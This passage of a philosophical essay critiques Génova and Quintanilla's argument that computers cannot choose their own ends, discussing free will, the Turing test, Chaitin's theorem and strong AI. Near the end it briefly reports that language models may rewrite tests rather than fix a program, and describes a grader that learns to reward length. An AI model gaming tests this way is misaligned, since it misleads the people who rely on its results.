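The same reasoning would give alternatives to a roulette wheel, but the wheel has no beliefs or desires, so it fails List's first condition. He also does not attribute free will to a simple chess computer, because a rule that takes each position to the next explains its moves just as well as treating it as an agent. He attributes free will only where treating a system as an agent clearly explains its behavior better.

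The philosopher Frank Martela went further in 2025 and argued that some existing systems have free will. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two examples, which are Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. Martela says we have to assume such agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them. He calls this functional free will and distinguishes it from physical free will. List rejects the distinction because he thinks free will belongs only to agents as agents. In his view there is no physical kind of free will, so the functional kind is not a lesser one.

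Génova and Quintanilla could accept nearly all of this. None of List's conditions requires an agent to be able to choose its ends, so a Humean robot could have free will in List's sense. His example of a system that takes initiative is a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds to unforeseen threats, but does not evaluate whether the coastline is worth guarding. Voyager is a slightly harder case because it sets its own tasks, but those tasks serve a meta-goal, since its makers told it to discover as many different things as it could.

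Cristiano Calì, a philosopher in Turin, holds a view closer to Génova and Quintanilla's. In *Free will and algorithms*, he thinks that engineers could reproduce compatibilist or random freedom, but never the kind in which a person originates her own actions. He imagines the chess computer Deep Blue playing one random move after every twelve good ones, and rightly says that the thirteenth move is not free. He then asks whether Deep Blue could lose on purpose, as a champion might out of kindness to a young opponent. His main reason for doubting that engineers could build this kind of freedom is that nobody knows what freedom is, so nobody knows what to build. This is a good reason not to expect a blueprint, but it does not show that people could never produce a free being without understanding how, as parents do.

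### Reasoning about ends

The dispute so far leaves it rather unclear what someone does when she chooses an end. If she has no reason, her choice looks arbitrary. If she has a reason, it seems to come from some further end, which a Humean will say was her real end all along.

Aristotle said that people deliberate about means and not ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai replied in a 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends", that real choices are rarely so simple, because most means require sacrificing something else the person cares about. A doctor who could save a patient only by lying to him is nominally choosing a means, but has to consider how much honesty matters.

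In the 1970s, David Wiggins drew attention to ends that are too vague to act on. A man who wants to be a good father, for example, has to work out what that would consist in before he can look for means, including whether it has more to do with earning money or with being at home for supper. Henry Richardson developed this idea in his 1994 book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. On his account, a person can rationally make an end more specific, or revise it, so that it fits better with the other things she cares about, without deriving the result from one supreme end.

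If this is right, reason does more than find means, which is a serious problem for the Humean robot. But it gives little support to Génova and Quintanilla's larger conclusion. Neither Wiggins's specification nor Richardson's search for a better fit requires the person to be free of prior causes. A program could also try out different versions of its goals and keep the ones that conflict least. Génova and Quintanilla would call coherence the program's meta-goal, but by that standard Richardson's reasoner has the same meta-goal.

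A Humean can also answer that the father always wanted to be a good father, and reflection only showed him what would satisfy that desire. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2012) describes how a desire for a goal can motivate each step that makes the goal more likely, and a Humean can treat the specific end as another such step. This works well if the desire already determined what would satisfy it, but less well if two fathers start with the same vague wish and the same facts and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. The Humean must then say that they differed in some other passion. Perhaps they did, but the explanation is weak if the only evidence for that passion is the conclusion it is supposed to explain.

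Ruth Chang, whom Génova and Quintanilla cite on why some choices are hard, comes nearest to the strong form of self-determination. She thinks the reasons for two careers can fail to favour either one without being exactly equal. A person can then commit herself to one of them, say medicine, and by doing so give herself a new reason to pursue it. In this way she at least partly makes medicine the better life for her, rather than discovering that it already was.

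Chang's view also gives Génova and Quintanilla the start of an answer to the problem of arbitrariness, since the commitment operates only where the other reasons have run out. A Humean will reply that the commitment is just another passion, formed later than the rest. A program could also do something similar. Suppose it gives teaching and medicine five points each, picks medicine at random and then adds a point to medicine, which gives it some reason to stay with its choice. Génova and Quintanilla would object that somebody wrote the rule for adding points. But a person's tendency to stand by her commitments also came from somewhere, presumably her genes and upbringing. If the origin of the rule disqualifies the program from self-determination, they need to explain why the origin of the tendency does not disqualify the person.

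## The Turing test, strong AI and the paper's reception

We might hope to recognise a being that chooses its own ends even without agreeing on what it takes to do so. Turing proposed a related test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing found the question of whether machines can think too vague, and offered this test as a replacement.

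Génova (2014) had already questioned such tests in *Dossier crítico sobre el libro*, where he discussed Arana's suggestion of a similar test to separate living things from lifeless ones. He objected that nobody could design it without first having some idea of what life is. He said Turing's test works only because we know beforehand that people pass it and machines do not. He also argued that a test needs a rigorous, formal definition to be effective and repeatable, and that an engineer can use the same definition to design a machine that passes.

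Génova's example was the CAPTCHA, a distorted word that visitors to a website must type to prove they are human. Programs kept getting better at reading the words, so designers had to keep changing the puzzles. By his standard, Turing's test has also stopped working, since chatbots now often pass for people in conversation.

The argument does not hold in general, though, because an exact definition lets an engineer attempt a problem but does not guarantee success. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, has an exact definition, and no algorithm can solve it for every program. People cannot solve it for every program either, so it could not be used to tell people from machines. Génova needs the narrower claim that a machine could pass any formal test that people can pass. This is plausible, but a believer in strong AI would agree with it.

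Génova extends the argument to tests of human origin, where it works less well. An android might forge a birth certificate, but that would not mean it had a mother. He concludes that whether something is a person is a metaphysical question, which no empirical test can settle. He thinks the same about the existence of God, the main subject of his comment.

### The double objection

Génova and Quintanilla object to the Turing test from both sides, that of the machine imitating a person and that of the interrogator.

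An engineer who builds a machine to imitate a person has to specify what it should do. But a free person has no preset goal, and Génova and Quintanilla ask how anyone could specify unspecified behaviour. They grant that a machine can imitate typical human behaviour, which is somewhat erratic and somewhat purposeful, and that engineers had already achieved this to some degree. But they argue that typical behaviour is an average, which an individual need not match.

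This requirement is stricter than Turing's. To pass his test, a machine only has to do something that a person might do, not what a particular free person would have done next. A forger painting a new Vermeer has the same advantage, since the picture only has to be one that Vermeer could have painted.

The objection from the interrogator's side is better. If a contestant types that she is bored and will not answer any more questions, she may have decided this for herself, or she may be a program instructed to feign boredom after twenty questions. The transcript is the same in both cases, so the interrogator cannot tell whether the refusal serves the contestant's own purpose or a programmer's. Génova and Quintanilla mention research on robots that refuse human orders, and say that these robots are only obeying their programmers.

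Génova and Quintanilla are right about this, but Turing did not design his test to detect free will. The abstract of *Are human beings humean robots?* gives a narrower target, the test as "a model to understand human intelligence". They accept that the test may still be useful as a research programme for AI, or as a criterion for artificial thought. They also say their objection is empty if human beings are not free.

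The two parts of the objection do not fit together very well. If the interrogator cannot tell free behaviour from a good imitation, the engineer's difficulty in specifying free behaviour will not stop the machine from passing the Turing test. A simpler objection would be that a machine could pass and still not be free.

Génova and Quintanilla also imagine a free person who decides to fail the test by pretending to be a machine. Turing had considered this, and expected slow, inaccurate arithmetic to give the person away. The case is a weak objection to the test anyway, because Turing took passing as evidence of thought but did not take failing as evidence against it.

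Génova and Quintanilla make a stranger claim about the cooperative contestant: if he decides to follow the interrogator's instructions rigorously, he no longer truly represents humanity. But on their own account, a person who chooses whether to pursue a given end is self-determined, at least in the weak sense, and the contestant has made this choice. Génova has since acknowledged that a free being can choose to behave like a robot.

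### Chaitin's theorem

Génova and Quintanilla cite the mathematician Gregory Chaitin to argue that no method can detect purposes. They say he proved that no algorithm can infallibly distinguish deterministic sequences of numbers from random ones, and they add in brackets that "deterministic" means with purpose and "random" means without.

In Chaitin's sense, a string of digits is random if no program much shorter than the string prints it. A million sevens in a row are not random, because a one-line program prints them. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but they are not random either, because a short program can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost certainly are random. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

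Now suppose that a 10,000-bit program could determine whether any given string is random. With a few more instructions, bringing it to perhaps 11,000 bits, it could go through all the million-bit strings and print the first random one. But no program anywhere near that short can print a random million-bit string. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

The theorem is sound, but it is not about purposes. A cipher clerk may toss coins to make an unbreakable key, because any pattern would help the enemy. The key is random but has a purpose. The paper's second chess machine may also play random moves, for its opponent's enjoyment. A planet's orbit is regular enough for a short program to calculate, but by Génova's own account in 2016 it has no purpose.

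Génova and Quintanilla do not need the theorem. If a free person and a program can produce the same transcript, nobody can tell them apart from the transcript alone, whether or not the interrogator follows an algorithm. The transcript leaves out the relevant fact, and more computing power would not recover it. But this means that what the free person typed was computable, and Génova and Quintanilla deny that free behaviour is computable.

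### Artificial free beings

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 to name a view he was arguing against. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols to produce sensible answers to questions he does not understand. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and Génova and Quintanilla's argument implies that it is not enough for choosing one's ends either.

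Like Searle, Génova and Quintanilla do not rule out artificial minds. They say that people might one day build a free being from organic or inorganic materials, perhaps even an electronic one. They point out that human reproduction already produces beings without predefined goals. They insist only that the new being would not be a computer of any era, a robot or an algorithmic machine, so we would have to invent another name for it.

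It is hard to tell how much of this is about machines and how much is about names. A washing machine is named for its job, so one that stops washing arguably should no longer be called a washing machine, even if the drum still turns. In the debate over strong AI, however, "computer" refers to a way of working, in which a processor reads an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next one.

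Suppose engineers leave a computer planning bus timetables on Friday and return on Monday to find it studying beetles instead. Suppose too that it really chose to do this, in whatever sense Génova and Quintanilla require. Its processor is still carrying out one instruction after another, just as it was on Friday.

Génova and Quintanilla could say that the device is no longer a computer, because it no longer has a predefined goal. A believer in strong AI can accept this. She thinks that a device could have a mind by running the right program, and this device would still be an example even if we didn't call it a computer. They could instead say that the story is impossible, because nothing that works by carrying out instructions could choose beetles. That claim would contradict strong AI, but it does not follow from the fact that we reserve the word "computer" for things with a fixed purpose.

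Génova and Quintanilla seem to want the stronger claim. They say that if an artificial being became free, it would be because it was more than a computer. But they do not say what more it would be, and when they explain why a computer cannot change its goal, they appeal to the definitions of the terms. Searle's argument may fail too, but he at least identifies something that following the rulebook seems to leave out.

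### Later uses of the argument

The Complutense University's *Publications in collaboration with researchers from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid* lists two related works from 2018: a conference paper on computational machines, free will and human reason, and a journal article on the principle of finality in computational machines.

In work published in 2024, Génova and two other colleagues applied the argument to mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. A digital copy would be a finite sequence of bits. Modern computers store programs and data in the same form, so one can treat any sequence of bits as a program. According to the 2018 paper, a program cannot be free. Génova and his colleagues infer that no finite sequence of bits can adequately represent a free mind, and therefore that nobody can transfer such a mind digitally, even from one biological brain to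 another. They do not rule out an analogue transfer.

This argument goes wrong when it moves from what the bits are to what they represent. A file containing a human genome is a finite sequence of bits, and a computer could in principle treat it as a program. The file is not free, but if a laboratory built the DNA from it and a child grew from that DNA, nobody would conclude that the child could not be free. A genome is not a mind, and a brain scan might leave out something essential, but that is a separate objection that does not follow from the equivalence of programs and data.

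Génova has also applied the criticism of instrumental reason to ethics. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, ask what we can learn about human ethics from trying to teach ethics to machines. They trace the idea of reason as an instrument for solving problems to Descartes and Hume, and object that it leaves out the question of which problems are worth solving. This is recognisably the objection to the Humean robot, although they do not use the term.

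Génova and colleagues begin with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm. To obey it, a robot would have to recognise human beings, foresee the effects of its actions and judge which effects are bad. They cite the 2018 paper only once, to support the claim that the problem of telling humans from non-humans may never have an algorithmic or empirical solution.

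The citation does not help them much. The 2018 paper argued that free choice does not show in behaviour, but a robot can avoid running people over without knowing whether they have free will. It can look for faces, body heat or a pulse. Génova and colleagues recognise that people have measurable biological characteristics, and their worry is more convincing when they turn to other beings that might deserve protection, such as intelligent machines or extraterrestrials. A robot would then need a test for dignity, and it is much less clear what that test should measure.

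They then discuss the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that collected 40 million responses about whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Génova and colleagues object to using such answers to teach machines ethics, because the majority may be biased. Researchers who want to correct the bias, or to keep sadists out of the sample, already rely on an idea of right and wrong that did not come from the survey. Génova, Moreno and González had made this case at greater length in 2022, without citing the 2018 paper.

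This is a good argument against settling ethics by majority vote, but a weaker one about what machines can learn. A machine could learn from people's arguments as well as their survey answers, including arguments that the majority is wrong, and it might learn to apply these to cases that their authors never considered. Génova and Quintanilla would reply that the result is still mechanical behaviour according to a code of rules, whether a programmer wrote the code or a machine learned it, but whether mechanical behaviour can amount to ethical reasoning is the point in dispute.

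### The translation and other readers

Ismail Fagundes and Mariana Rocha Bernardi translated the paper into Portuguese for the journal *Kalagatos* in 2022, when they were doctoral students in philosophy at the University of Caxias do Sul in Brazil. In a note, they suggest that human self-determination, as the paper presents it, seems to be a middle way between reason enslaved by the passions and a simple data-processing machine.

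Génova and Quintanilla instead group the Humean being with the computing machine and contrast both with self-determination. The word "panfisicalismo" in the translation, which calls them Génova and Navarro, may also mislead readers. It suggests that everything is physical, but the argument concerns panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious.

The paper seems to have had little influence otherwise. Génova himself wrote or co-wrote the works on uploading and machine ethics that cite it. There is little sign that independent philosophers have taken up the proof or tried to refute it.

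### Whether progress in AI supports the thesis

Génova and Quintanilla say in their introduction that they want to challenge a research programme inspired by Hume's view of human nature, and that they think current developments in AI support them. They do not say which developments they mean.

The remark is harder to defend now that engineers train so many systems instead of writing out their rules. Génova and colleagues describe a program that learns to grade school essays. It measures features such as spelling and sentence length, then adjusts the weight it gives to each until its marks agree with those of expert teachers. Suppose the teachers' favourite essays were all long. The program might put most of the weight on length. It could then give top marks to a student who pasted in the same paragraph forty times, even though the teachers wanted good writing and nobody wanted length for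 its own sake.

Language models also learn by adjusting numerical weights, though on a far larger scale, and they sometimes pursue goals that their makers did not specify. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

Génova and Quintanilla would call both systems hetero-determined, because the training data and the method of adjustment came from outside and neither system chose its aim. This seems right, since acquiring an aim by accident is not the same as choosing it. But their usual reply, that a disobedient robot is only obeying its programmers, doesn't fit here. It works for a robot whose programmers wrote down when it should refuse, but nobody specified that the grading program should reward repetition. They could also say that the program has failed at its purpose, as a slow clock does. That is true, but anyone who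 wants to predict the program's marks needs to know that it is aiming for length.

If Génova and Quintanilla had in mind a research programme that aimed to produce intelligent behaviour by optimising for given objectives, then progress in AI counts against them, because systems trained in this way now hold conversations and write software. They can answer that these abilities do not show that the systems choose their own ends. But if free choice does not show in behaviour, as they argue against Turing, then a failure to produce systems with these abilities would not have supported their thesis about freedom either.
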